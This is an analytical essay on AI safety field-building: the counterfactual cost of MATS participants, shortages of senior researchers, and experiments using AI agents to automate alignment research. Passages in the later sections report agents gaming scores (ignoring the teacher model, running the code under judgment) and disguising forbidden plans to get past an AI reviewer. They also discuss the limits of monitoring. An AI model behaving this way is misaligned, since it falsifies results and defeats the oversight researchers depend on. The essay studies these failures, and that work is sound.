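Some of the keen people whom MATS selects would have entered the field anyway. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would probably have been doing without the programme. Independent alignment research without a mentor was the answer given by 24 per cent, while another 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor. Only 21 per cent said they would have been doing something else at a technology company.

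So at least 37 per cent would have been working on alignment that winter anyway. Others would no doubt have arrived a year or two later. Kidd puts the cost of each additional participant at $40,800, or about $4.1 million for 100 people. If 80 of them end up in safety, the cost of each researcher added depends on how many of the 80 would have got there without MATS:

| Out of 100 participants, number who would have entered the field anyway | Researchers added | Cost of each |
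|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $51,000 |
| 37 | 43 | $95,000 |
| 67 | 13 | $314,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $816,000 |

The proportion in the third row comes from BlueDot. In an analysis that *Field Building Analysis* cites, BlueDot found that 123 of 342 people who took its 2022 course were working on AI safety, but that only 20 of them were doing so because of the course. MATS is much more intensive than an online course, so it may change more careers. It is also much more selective, so more of its participants might have entered the field anyway. Even $314,000 would be a reasonable price for someone who stays in the field for ten years, since employing a researcher for one year costs about that much.

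But the $40,800 figure leaves out mentors' time. In 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors said that time spent on one more participant would come out of their own research. The cost has probably risen, too. The winter 2027 programme offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month in computing power for technical work, according to MATS (2026). A participant who used the full allowance would cost more than $60,000 before housing and meals.

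Helping someone get a job also doesn't necessarily add a researcher to the field. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their skills, but 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. If a lab has one vacancy and a MATS alumnus gets it because of a good reference, the lab may get a better researcher than it otherwise would have, but it still employs the same number of researchers.

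MATS could measure its effect much better with the method that Jacob and Lefgren used for medical grants, because its mentors rank their applicants and put those who narrowly miss an offer on a waiting list. Each mentor takes only one or a few people, so MATS would have to combine data from many mentors and several years.

MATS alumni said that on average they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35 per cent would have come for nothing. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 and used the savings to admit about 18 more people. It heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. This supports dy's proposal to pay less and hire more, at least for beginners and for a few months. But the alumni responses may understate the pay people need, because alumni already know how much the programme helped them and people who couldn't afford to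 come aren't included. The stipend for winter 2027 is back to the equivalent of $40 an hour.

### Whether the newcomers are getting better

Kidd says mentors' ratings and scores on a programming test have risen steadily. One critic replied that it was "very very obvious" that the typical participant had got worse, and that by the end of a recent programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. A participant in both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had gone down slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very incompetent ones. This participant agreed that some of the later group had never thought much about the danger, but said most were very concerned.

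Kidd and his critic are largely measuring different things. A programme can easily test whether applicants can write code, and they can practise for the test. It is harder to tell whether they will notice that a project is publishable but useless. A falling acceptance rate doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the rate depends on how many people apply. The critic even counted the fall as a warning, since a prestigious programme attracts more people who have learned what selectors want to hear.

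Publications are another imperfect measure. In a 2026 announcement, MATS counted more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, an average of about 60 each, which is good evidence that other researchers read the work. But 68 per cent of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey had published alignment research, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which most counts of academic papers would miss.

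Comparing universities, companies and nonprofits by their papers would be even less informative. Someone at MATS often writes a paper with a mentor from Anthropic or a university, so the same paper could count for all three. AISI's Inspect software and its private reports to ministers would hardly count. Companies can also keep their most useful results to themselves. And a method that makes models both safer and more capable will attract citations from people who care only about capability, so the most cited safety research may be the work most likely to have been done without a safety lab.

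### What employers say they lack

Late in 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Their main complaint was the familiar shortage of senior people who can supervise others, which held technical organisations back even when they had money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the work suffers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because they have little room for hiring mistakes.

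AI may be making this worse. Managers told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when AI writes bad code, while beginners often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, but they expected people who can invent a new one to become more valuable within two years.

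The number of beginners is growing very quickly. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, told 80,000 Hours that programmes would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted the year before, though about a fifth of fellows attend more than one programme. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an analysis of job advertisements at eight safety organisations, classifies only 6 per cent of the vacancies as open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent have explicitly senior titles. Many jobs are never advertised, but it is hard to see where most of the 2,000 will find work unless somebody founds new labs or existing ones find more supervisors.

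*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' work experience, who found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made, even though the field is short of experienced people. If employers trust only recommendations from people they know, someone who has managed engineers for 15 years elsewhere has almost no recommendations they would trust. Part of the shortage may therefore come from how labs hire, as it did at MIRI, and higher salaries would do little to fix that.

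Kidd argued in his 2025 essay that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who found and build organisations. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year and mentor applications 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, MATS applications would rise almost sixfold in three years while the number of working researchers doubled. Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraint. He admitted that he had an obvious conflict of interest as a founder, that many of his claims lacked evidence, and that he had written the essay with ChatGPT.

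Applications are a poor measure of unused talent, but 80,000 Hours gives an example that supports him. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its training programme. But when it advertised for someone to help run the programme, only a few qualified people applied.

The best objections to Kidd concern the quality of what founders build. One experienced commenter thought starting a research organisation was among the hardest jobs in the field, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing and seldom find out if they were wrong. Another said there was little point in starting a fifth company to test models or a fourth to do interpretability. A third, who had helped MIRI recruit between 2018 and 2020, said the person whose career they had most obviously changed left an ordinary job a few months later to make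 OpenAI's models more powerful.

Sources largely agree that supervisors and organisers are scarce, but they are less independent than they seem. MATS and 80,000 Hours both exist to bring people into the field, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of both. Surveys of safety workers have a similar problem. Coefficient Giving asked several hundred people what had influenced their careers, and over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that they listed their influences without prompting, which makes the answers more convincing. But the foundation wanted to evaluate its own grants, and it chose people who were already in the field or looked promising. This excluded people who took a course, disliked it and chose another career.

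### Experts on the field's mistakes, and on money

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which FAR AI published. He reports that they disagreed about the field's mistakes more than an outsider might expect. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Three said the field had neglected the public and government for too long.

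Some of these complaints repeat what MIRI's critics had said years earlier, and the experiments the experts preferred are now the normal way to work. Evan Hubinger partly defended MIRI, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did its theoretical work. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to reach, and he didn't raise every subject with everyone, so nine out of 17 is not a measure of opinion in the field.

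None of the most common complaints was that the field had too little money. This is only weak evidence that poor judgement did more damage than a lack of money, because McLean asked about mistakes, and few people would call a shortage of money a mistake.

Experts can also be wrong about what money would do. In 2009 Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on human-level AI, most of them AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median forecast as a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would pass a Turing test, which means conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, they moved their forecasts by only a few years.

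Because of a typo, some of the questions said $1 billion instead, so it isn't clear how large a sum everyone had in mind. But companies have since spent far more than $100 billion on AI, much of it on computing power, and chatbots could hold a long, natural conversation well before 2040. Some of that progress would have come anyway. Still, people who knew the subject well seem to have badly underestimated what money could do, perhaps because they imagined spending it on more researchers like themselves. Safety experts who say their field can't use much more money may be making the same mistake.

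## Experiments on using AI and computing power in place of scarce researchers

Buying computing power was largely how companies passed the limits that experts expected in 2009. Safety donors may now be able to do something similar. If AI systems can do safety research, donors can buy research directly by paying for chips and models, and a shortage of capable researchers matters less.

Attracting more researchers pushes up everyone's pay, but the thousandth copy of an AI model costs about as much to run as the first, as long as there are enough chips. A researcher who costs $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour. In one 2026 experiment, an AI agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. At that price, $300,000 buys 75,000 hours. Even if ten of those hours were worth only one hour of a researcher's time, the donor would get the equivalent of nearly four researchers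 for a year.

The work that AI systems can't do limits the gain from using them. If they take over a share *f* of every project and people do the rest, the same people can finish 1/(1 − *f*) times as many projects. That is five times as many if *f* is 80 per cent, and 20 times if it is 95 per cent. But if checking an agent's work takes people as long as doing it themselves, there is no gain.

### Why computing power improved AI so much

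The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* recounts that neural networks were a clever idea that languished for decades because computers were too slow and datasets too small. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li used an online labour service to collect millions of small human judgments about what photographs showed. She released the database, ImageNet, in 2009 and started a competition for programs that recognise images. A few years later, a graduate student named Alex Krizhevsky trained a neural network on ImageNet and won the competition easily.

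ImageNet also gave researchers a way to score their models. A network learns by guessing, measuring its error and adjusting, so it needs a way to check its guesses. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next word of existing text, and a computer can check those predictions without human help. Companies could therefore improve their models by using more chips and text, without finding a new insight for each improvement.

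More recent training rewards models for code that runs and for correct mathematical answers. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the more easily a computer can verify a task's result, the easier the task is to automate. If he is right, computing power will help safety research most where there is already a good way to score the results.

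### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

People who doubt that money can buy research often point to "research taste", the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

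The model under test describes an experiment, a second AI system writes all the code and runs it on a single chip, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of chip time. The second system is the same in every run, so a model can't win by being a better programmer. Twenty-four human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, attempted the problems under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the subject first and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

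Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same result as the best expert on a problem in half the chip time. An average run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months. So the time models need to reach an expert's level is falling quickly, but their results are improving beyond that level much more slowly.

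Spending more money seemed to improve the AI's judgment somewhat. When the researchers made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer while its experiments ran, its estimated efficiency rose by 38 per cent and its costs by 53 per cent. The efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be a poor setting for great insights. One clear advantage of the experts was that the best of them measured how much results varied by luck and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

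### AI agents on alignment problems

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a trial in which AI agents worked on the problem from the Superalignment team's best-known paper, how to train a strong model on a weak model's answers. As in that paper, the score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the strong model recovered, from 0 to 1.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, scored 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. Their work cost about $18,000, including model training. If the two people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time cost about $17,000, so the agents got a much better result for similar money.

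Some agents tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge to get the answer. Anthropic disqualified both tricks. The best legitimate method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so it is weak evidence that such methods can't work on real products, but it does show that a method can score almost perfectly on small models and make little difference elsewhere.

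In a larger experiment that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known faults, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared their results with each other.

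Three to five public tests measured each fault, and the agents never saw the questions. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve on every test to score well. A method that removes 90 per cent of the errors on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also kept one test secret from the agents and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

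The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers averaging 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never learned how it did, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 that had received a score. A fairer test of whether the agents needed human ideas compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Experienced people's suggestions may no longer add much on problems like these, where somebody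 has already written good tests.

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. Most involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In a few cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an AI reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks.

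The agents' method has also had some success on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which received all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scores 72 per cent. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults. Still, this experiment gives better evidence than the April trial did that computing power can produce useful safety work. Both experiments came from the fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells the agents.

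### What OpenAI's mathematics says about buying inspiration

The writer dy doubted that a donor's $1 billion could buy a proof that P differs from NP. A large test of this view came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and most results were produced with one fixed procedure and an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

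International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the papers include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a solution to an operator algebras problem from the 1940s. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions for ten earlier results at roughly $2,000 in total, at OpenAI's ordinary prices.

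This refutes the strong claim that nobody can buy mathematical ideas. The model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of the problems, and OpenAI also paid for the attempts at the other 91 per cent. A buyer who will accept any good theorem gets a lot for the money, but dy's donor wanted a particular one, and a success rate across thousands of problems is a poor guide to the chance of proving it. That chance would be easier to estimate if OpenAI published the problems its model failed to solve, as the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

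The low price also excludes the cost of building the model, which took a great deal of money and some of the world's scarcest researchers. But once such a model is on sale, a lab can pay to use it by the hour without recruiting those researchers.

### Why a checker matters

About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Buying many attempts works well in mathematics because a wrong proof that fails the check wastes only computing time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error in one had spread to the other two. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error.

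Suppose an agent makes 300 attempts at a problem and 1 per cent of them are right. A perfect checker would accept only the three correct answers. A human reviewer who also approves 5 per cent of the wrong answers would accept about 15 of them, so only one in six accepted answers would be correct. Paying for more attempts doesn't improve that ratio, and training the agent to win the reviewer's approval makes it worse.

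Even checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts close to his own field and thought only seven were relevant.

Some safety questions have a reasonable substitute for Lean's automatic proof checking, such as counting how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches or how many hostile prompts work. But nobody can check in this way whether a well-behaved model would still behave well once it was sure nobody was watching, or whether today's methods will work for far more capable systems. Chen and colleagues add that some faults are too new or rare for anyone to have written a test, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes trying hundreds of remedies expensive.

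Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even AI agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe. When developers select for work that reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain are mostly the kind reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that don't look like human ones, or use arguments that people can't follow. Copies of a model also tend to miss the same errors. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious errors, both will miss only 1 per cent of them. For two copies of one model, the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

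### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

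Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, although both could see their spending and were encouraged to use the rest. So more money would not have helped these agents, much as it would not have helped MIRI in 2011. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since come out.

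METR found a similar weakness in November when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of a safety lab's ordinary work. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think most tests of that possibility use problems that are easy to score. Their main evidence for this chasm is the rejected papers, which come from a study all three helped write. The study shows a wide gap in mid-2026, but a single study can't show whether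 the gap is growing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that the real research tasks it can handle are much shorter than benchmark trends predict. At OpenAI, the gap grew between June and October.

TasteVal contains some evidence on the other side. For four of its problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out what a good result was. Opus 5.0 kept about 49 per cent of its usual efficiency, and the older Opus 4.5 kept about 40 per cent. If the gap were growing, the newer model should have lost more. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and each problem still had a score, even though it was hidden, while many safety questions have none.

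Anthropic argues, by contrast, that agents may not need taste if they can try a huge number of cheap experiments, but its own trial supports this only for a problem with a score. It also hopes that better ways of training strong models under weak supervision will eventually teach AI systems to judge work that has no clear score. That would remove much of the difficulty, but nobody has shown that it works.

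Taste may also be learnable from records of past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that 11 leading models judged management research ideas little better than chance, but that training models on journals' publication decisions greatly improved their judgment. Safety funders could try this with their own accepted and rejected proposals. But a model trained that way would learn the funders' preferences, including any mistaken ones.

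### Who can afford this

Small labs can afford experiments like these. The April trial cost less than a month of a researcher's time at the invented lab's rates, and both experiments mainly used small models that anyone can download. But spending much more on one project may bring little benefit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models had up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent, so at best the AI models were better value than people only up to about $3,300 of spending. Those models are now out of date, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

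Only an AI company can easily test a method on its next product, as Anthropic did twice. Outsiders can also have trouble using publicly sold models for safety research, because the safeguards may block it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight problems.

Outsiders who need a lot of computing power usually depend on donations. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, promised British researchers computing power worth $50 million a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider community working on the safety and security of AI agents, with a share for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

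At TasteVal's price of $2.50 an hour, $50 million would buy 20 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to keep about 2,300 running all year. The same sum in cash would employ 167 researchers at $300,000 each. But the gift can't pay salaries and, like the credits promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, is worth less than cash. It also doesn't cover the use of Claude or GPT. An average Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal cost $282, of which at most $100 went on the chip and nearly all the rest on AI models. British labs will have to find money for the models elsewhere or use open ones. Nvidia is also giving its own product to support research that may make customers more willing to use AI agents.

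### What people are still needed for

Chen and colleagues' agents did well without human ideas, but people had chosen the ten faults, selected the tests and decided what to keep secret. Agents are much weaker at choosing questions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' ideas with those in human papers on the same subjects. The best of several ideas matched 42 per cent of the points about the general problem, but only 16 per cent of those about what earlier research had missed and 12 per cent of those about method. This is only a rough sign of poor judgment, because an idea can differ from the human one without being worse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and agents creating benchmarks together and found that people still played a pivotal part, especially in forming ideas.

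Judging proposals is also hard for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for a human expert. The same model scored only 48 per cent when given less time to think, so more computing power may improve this ability too. The researchers themselves often disagreed until they had discussed the proposals and revised their scores. A funder short of grantmakers could use such a model to sort applications, but not yet to decide between the good ones.

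People also have to decide which results to trust. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that agents can't reliably find where another agent has gamed a score. Anthropic expects the main constraint on alignment research to become checking experiments, rather than thinking of them. Most of the people who can check them are senior researchers, who are already scarce, and agents give them much more to read. One person spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods from the August experiment would need 20 weeks.
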